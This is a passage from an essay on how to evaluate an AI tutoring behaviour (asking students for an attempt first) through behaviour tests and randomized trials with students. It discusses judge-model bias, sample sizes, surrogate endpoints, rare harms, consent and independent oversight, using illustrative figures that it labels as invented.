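The third rule matters because students will push back. In ImpactBench, the simulated psychology student did so until Claude wrote the whole essay. Never giving the answer would be too strict, since an adult may have good reasons for wanting it. One hint is a guess at a sensible compromise, and the trial would show whether it is enough.

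The behaviour test needs conversations where the assistant should ask the user for an attempt and conversations where it shouldn't, such as one with a parent whose child has just swallowed bleach. If the test had only the first kind, a model that always asked would get a perfect score. Suppose there are 200 of each. The ordinary assistant asks for an attempt in 24 of the 200 learning conversations, and the new version asks in 182, or 91 percent (95 percent interval 87 to 95). In the other 200 conversations, the new version asks eight times.

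Researchers should check the judge model against human experts separately for each version. Schultzberg shows why with an example that also works here. Suppose the share of good replies rises from 63 percent in the old version to 65 percent in the new one. The judge recognises 90 percent of the old version's good replies but only 87 percent of the new version's, perhaps because they are less familiar. It also wrongly passes 5 percent of bad replies from either version. The measured pass rates are:

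old version: 0.90 × 63 + 0.05 × 37 = 58.55 percent

new version: 0.87 × 65 + 0.05 × 35 = 58.30 percent

The new version is better but appears slightly worse, and running more conversations wouldn't correct this.

The two versions should also match in accuracy, warmth and willingness to help. Researchers can check this in a smaller study before the main trial, as Kirk and colleagues did for coherence.

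Asking the student for an attempt unavoidably delays the answer. To separate the effect of trying from the effect of waiting, researchers could have the comparison version ask an unrelated question, such as what format the student would like. But a developer deciding whether to change its product would learn more from a comparison with the assistant people already use.

### Testing the behaviour on people

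Researchers recruit 2,940 first-year university students who already use a chatbot for coursework. Chance gives half of them the ordinary assistant and half the version that asks first. All of them take an exam without AI and fill in a wellbeing questionnaire before they start. Three months later, the researchers measure three things:

- **Unassisted skill.** The students take a supervised exam without AI. It includes finding mistakes in finished work and one kind of problem that they haven't practised. The graders don't know which version each student had.
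- **Wellbeing.** The students answer the same questionnaire again, along with questions about how competent they feel.
- **Usefulness.** The researchers record how long coursework takes with the assistant, how good the work is and whether students still use the assistant.

The wellbeing measure determines how many students the trial needs. Ruling out a fall in wellbeing of 0.1 SD takes about 1,470 students per group, if a fifth drop out and students' earlier and later answers correlate at 0.5. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a p-value below 0.005, rather than the usual 0.05, for new claims about the effects of AI. Even at that threshold, a trial of this size would probably detect a gain in skill of about 0.11 SD, if exam scores before and after correlate at 0.7.

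The researchers publish their rules for success before the trial begins. The results below are invented.

| Outcome | New version compared with ordinary version | 95 percent interval | Rule set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted exam | +0.14 SD | +0.08 to +0.20 | Whole interval above zero |
| Life satisfaction | −0.02 SD | −0.09 to +0.05 | Whole interval above −0.10 |
| Time spent on coursework | +9% | +5% to +13% | Whole interval below +15% |

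In this example, the new version passes all three. If the interval for life satisfaction had run from −0.15 to −0.01, the new version would have failed, no matter how much the students had learned. The limits of 0.10 SD and 15 percent are judgements about how much loss is acceptable in return for skill, so students should help set them.

The guidelines suggest stating results in a form that makes their limits clear. Here, the statement would be that among first-year students at these universities, assignment to the version that asks first raised unassisted exam scores by 0.14 SD (0.08 to 0.20) over three months, compared with the ordinary version. Applying the result to schoolchildren or to another model would require more evidence. Showing that either version is better than having no assistant would require a third group without one.

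### Repeating the trial and monitoring the result

An independent team should repeat the trial before anyone relies on its result. The guidelines cite evidence that repeat studies in the social and behavioural sciences typically produce effects less than half as large as the originals, so a gain of 0.14 SD could easily turn out to be 0.07 SD.

Further trials should cover other models, subjects and kinds of people. Manyara and colleagues note that a surrogate endpoint that works for one treatment or cancer stage may not work for another. People can also apply findings of harm too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors applied CAST's result to patients with heart conditions the trial didn't study.

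After several trials, researchers could estimate how much the behaviour score has to rise before a benefit becomes likely. Suppose each 10-point rise in the score goes with a gain of 0.02 SD in unassisted skill, and predictions for a new model are accurate to within 0.08 SD. The predicted gain from a 20-point rise is then 0.04 SD, but the real effect could be negative. Researchers could fairly safely predict a gain only if the score rose by more than 40 points. Medical statisticians call this minimum the surrogate threshold effect.

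Estimating the threshold well takes many trials. Schultzberg simulated a rule for approving product changes, which was meant to keep useless or harmful changes below 5 percent of approvals. Even when based on 100 past experiments, the rule missed this target in a fifth of the simulations. Developers are unlikely to run 100 three-month trials of one behaviour. A developer with five or six could reasonably use the score to check minor updates to an assistant it had already tested, but should still run a trial before a large change.

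Developers who trust a score may stop running trials on versions that pass, and then they won't notice if the score stops predicting benefits. Schultzberg proposes testing a random sample of the approved changes on people anyway. The developer of an assistant that asks first could keep a small random group of consenting users on the ordinary version and give both groups an unassisted test each term.

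### Obstacles and remedies

Recruitment, three months of use and the analysis could take most of a year, and the developer may replace the model before the trial is finished. Researchers can ask the developer to keep one version unchanged for the trial, or use a downloadable model that nobody can withdraw, but the result will still apply to an old model. The best remedy is a short skill test after four weeks. When a new model arrives, researchers can run the behaviour test and a four-week trial on it, then check whether its four-week results match the old model's. If they don't, the new model needs a full trial.

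Students who dislike answering questions can open another chatbot. Suppose asking questions first raises skill by 0.20 SD among students who bring all their work to the assistant, but 30 percent take their work elsewhere and gain nothing. The average gain is then 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.14 SD. Researchers should report this average, because counting only the students who stay would introduce self-selection bias. With permission, they can also record how often students open other chatbots. If many leave, a developer that adds a helpful behaviour alone could lose customers, which is an argument for several companies to adopt it together.

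An assistant can also affect people who never use it. If a course awards a fixed number of top grades, a student who earns one with the assistant's help leaves one fewer for classmates. Students may also share answers with classmates in the other group, which would make the two versions look more alike than they are. To measure these effects, researchers can assign different classes to have different shares of students get the new version. In classes where most students have it, they can then compare those who don't with students in classes where nobody does.

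This requires a larger trial, because classmates tend to have similar scores. The number of students needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of students per class and ρ is the correlation between classmates' scores. With classes of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the trial needs 3.4 times as many students. It therefore makes sense to run the simpler trial first, and the larger one only if the behaviour seems worth adopting.

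Rare, severe harm is the hardest problem for a trial of this size. If a version of an assistant seriously harms 1 user in 1,000, the chance of seeing no cases among 3,000 users is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. Finding no cases therefore rules out only rates above about 1 in 1,000. In general, when there are no cases among n people, the highest plausible rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. In the student trial, only 1,470 people have the new version, so the limit is about 1 in 490. Among 100 million users, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 100,000 people harmed, and the average results could still look good.

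The best remedy is to release the new version in stages to randomly chosen users, with a list of serious harms to look for and a rule for when to stop. If a million people get it and a million don't, a harm that it causes in 1 in 10,000 users should produce about 100 extra cases. The trial itself should report how many people got much worse, as well as the average result. Manyara and colleagues describe a cancer trial in which the main outcome was how long patients lived without their disease getting worse. The researchers also counted deaths, found more among patients taking the drug, and ended the trial early.

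Participants should consent separately to a three-month study of their wellbeing and be free to leave. Accepting a product's terms is weak consent to such a study, even though a company can compare two versions of a button without asking each user. Researchers could describe the two versions of the product in neutral terms beforehand and afterwards explain exactly how they differ. Manyara and colleagues want researchers to tell participants when a trial's main outcome is a surrogate endpoint, but couldn't find a published protocol that did. Researchers should state in the consent form that an exam at three months is a proxy for what people will be able to do in ten years.

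Paying each student $100 would cost $294,000, before staff and computing. Most university researchers would find that expensive, though a large AI company would not. Researchers can get more from the money by varying several factors at once in the same people, as Kirk and colleagues did, so that each comparison uses the whole sample. This works well unless one factor changes the effect of another.

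### Who should run the trials?

A developer can supply the two versions and the usage records, but it also has the most to gain from a favorable result. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes the philosopher Holman's argument that drug companies' financial interests seriously distorted the research on the heart drugs.

Ideally, the company would provide the assistant, and an outside team would assign participants, give the tests and analyse the data. Before the trial starts, the team should register its outcomes, sample size, analysis and rules for success. Under the guidelines, someone independent should also confirm that the team registered these before the trial and that the code produces the published results. Other analysts should then reanalyse the data using reasonable alternative methods. In a large study of the social and behavioural sciences, 74 percent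 of such reanalyses reached the same conclusion as the original, but only 34 percent closely matched its numbers.

Outside researchers also need access to data that companies hold. In a pilot that Anthropic (2026) describes, groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR designed their own studies of Claude, each based on about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and anything that might help people break its rules, but it had no other say over the findings, and the groups could publish unflattering ones.

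The pilot gave outsiders real independence, but within limits set by Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the company chose groups it already knew, and its own staff made the final decision about what data to share. The groups saw only summaries written by Claude, never the conversations. Anthropic warns that such summaries can overstate problems, especially when a question forces Claude to find one in every conversation. It also found the pilot slow and costly to run.

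These arrangements protect privacy, and testers from Imperial College London couldn't identify any users from the data. But the arrangements don't allow the kind of trial described here. Each study used a separate random sample, so researchers couldn't follow the same people over time, assign them different versions of Claude or connect their conversations with exam results. With volunteers' consent, a company could share their linked records through an independent data holder without exposing anyone else's conversations.

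### What digital-health standards already ask for

Health researchers have written standards that cover much of what a validated protocol would contain. SPIRIT-AI is a checklist for planning clinical trials of AI. Researchers use it to specify in advance what the system is for, how people will interact with it and what they will do if the model changes. A companion checklist, CONSORT-AI, is for reporting the finished trial, including which version of the algorithm it used. STARE-HI, an older standard for digital systems in healthcare, covers how a system fits into people's work and its unintended consequences.

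SPIRIT-Surrogate, the checklist from Manyara and colleagues, would apply to a trial that relied on a behaviour score. The researchers would have to name the outcome the score stands in for, give evidence that the score is valid for this kind of product and these users, and say whether the trial is large and long enough to detect harm. They would also have to state any plans to check the result against the real outcome.

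All four standards cover how to plan or report studies, not which products people may use. Some health systems also set evidence standards for the products themselves. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence asks for stronger evidence from digital products that treat or diagnose people than from those that only inform them. Germany lets doctors prescribe approved health apps at public insurers' expense if the maker shows a benefit in a comparative study. It can also list an app provisionally while the maker gathers that evidence. A general assistant that helps with homework is not a health product, so these schemes wouldn't normally cover it.

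Germany's approach would still suit a behaviour with promising early results, as long as the provisional period had a firm deadline. Without one, the follow-up may never happen. Manyara and colleagues cite a survey of heart trials that used surrogate endpoints as their main outcomes. Only 27 percent of those trials led to a later trial that checked the result against outcomes that mattered to patients.
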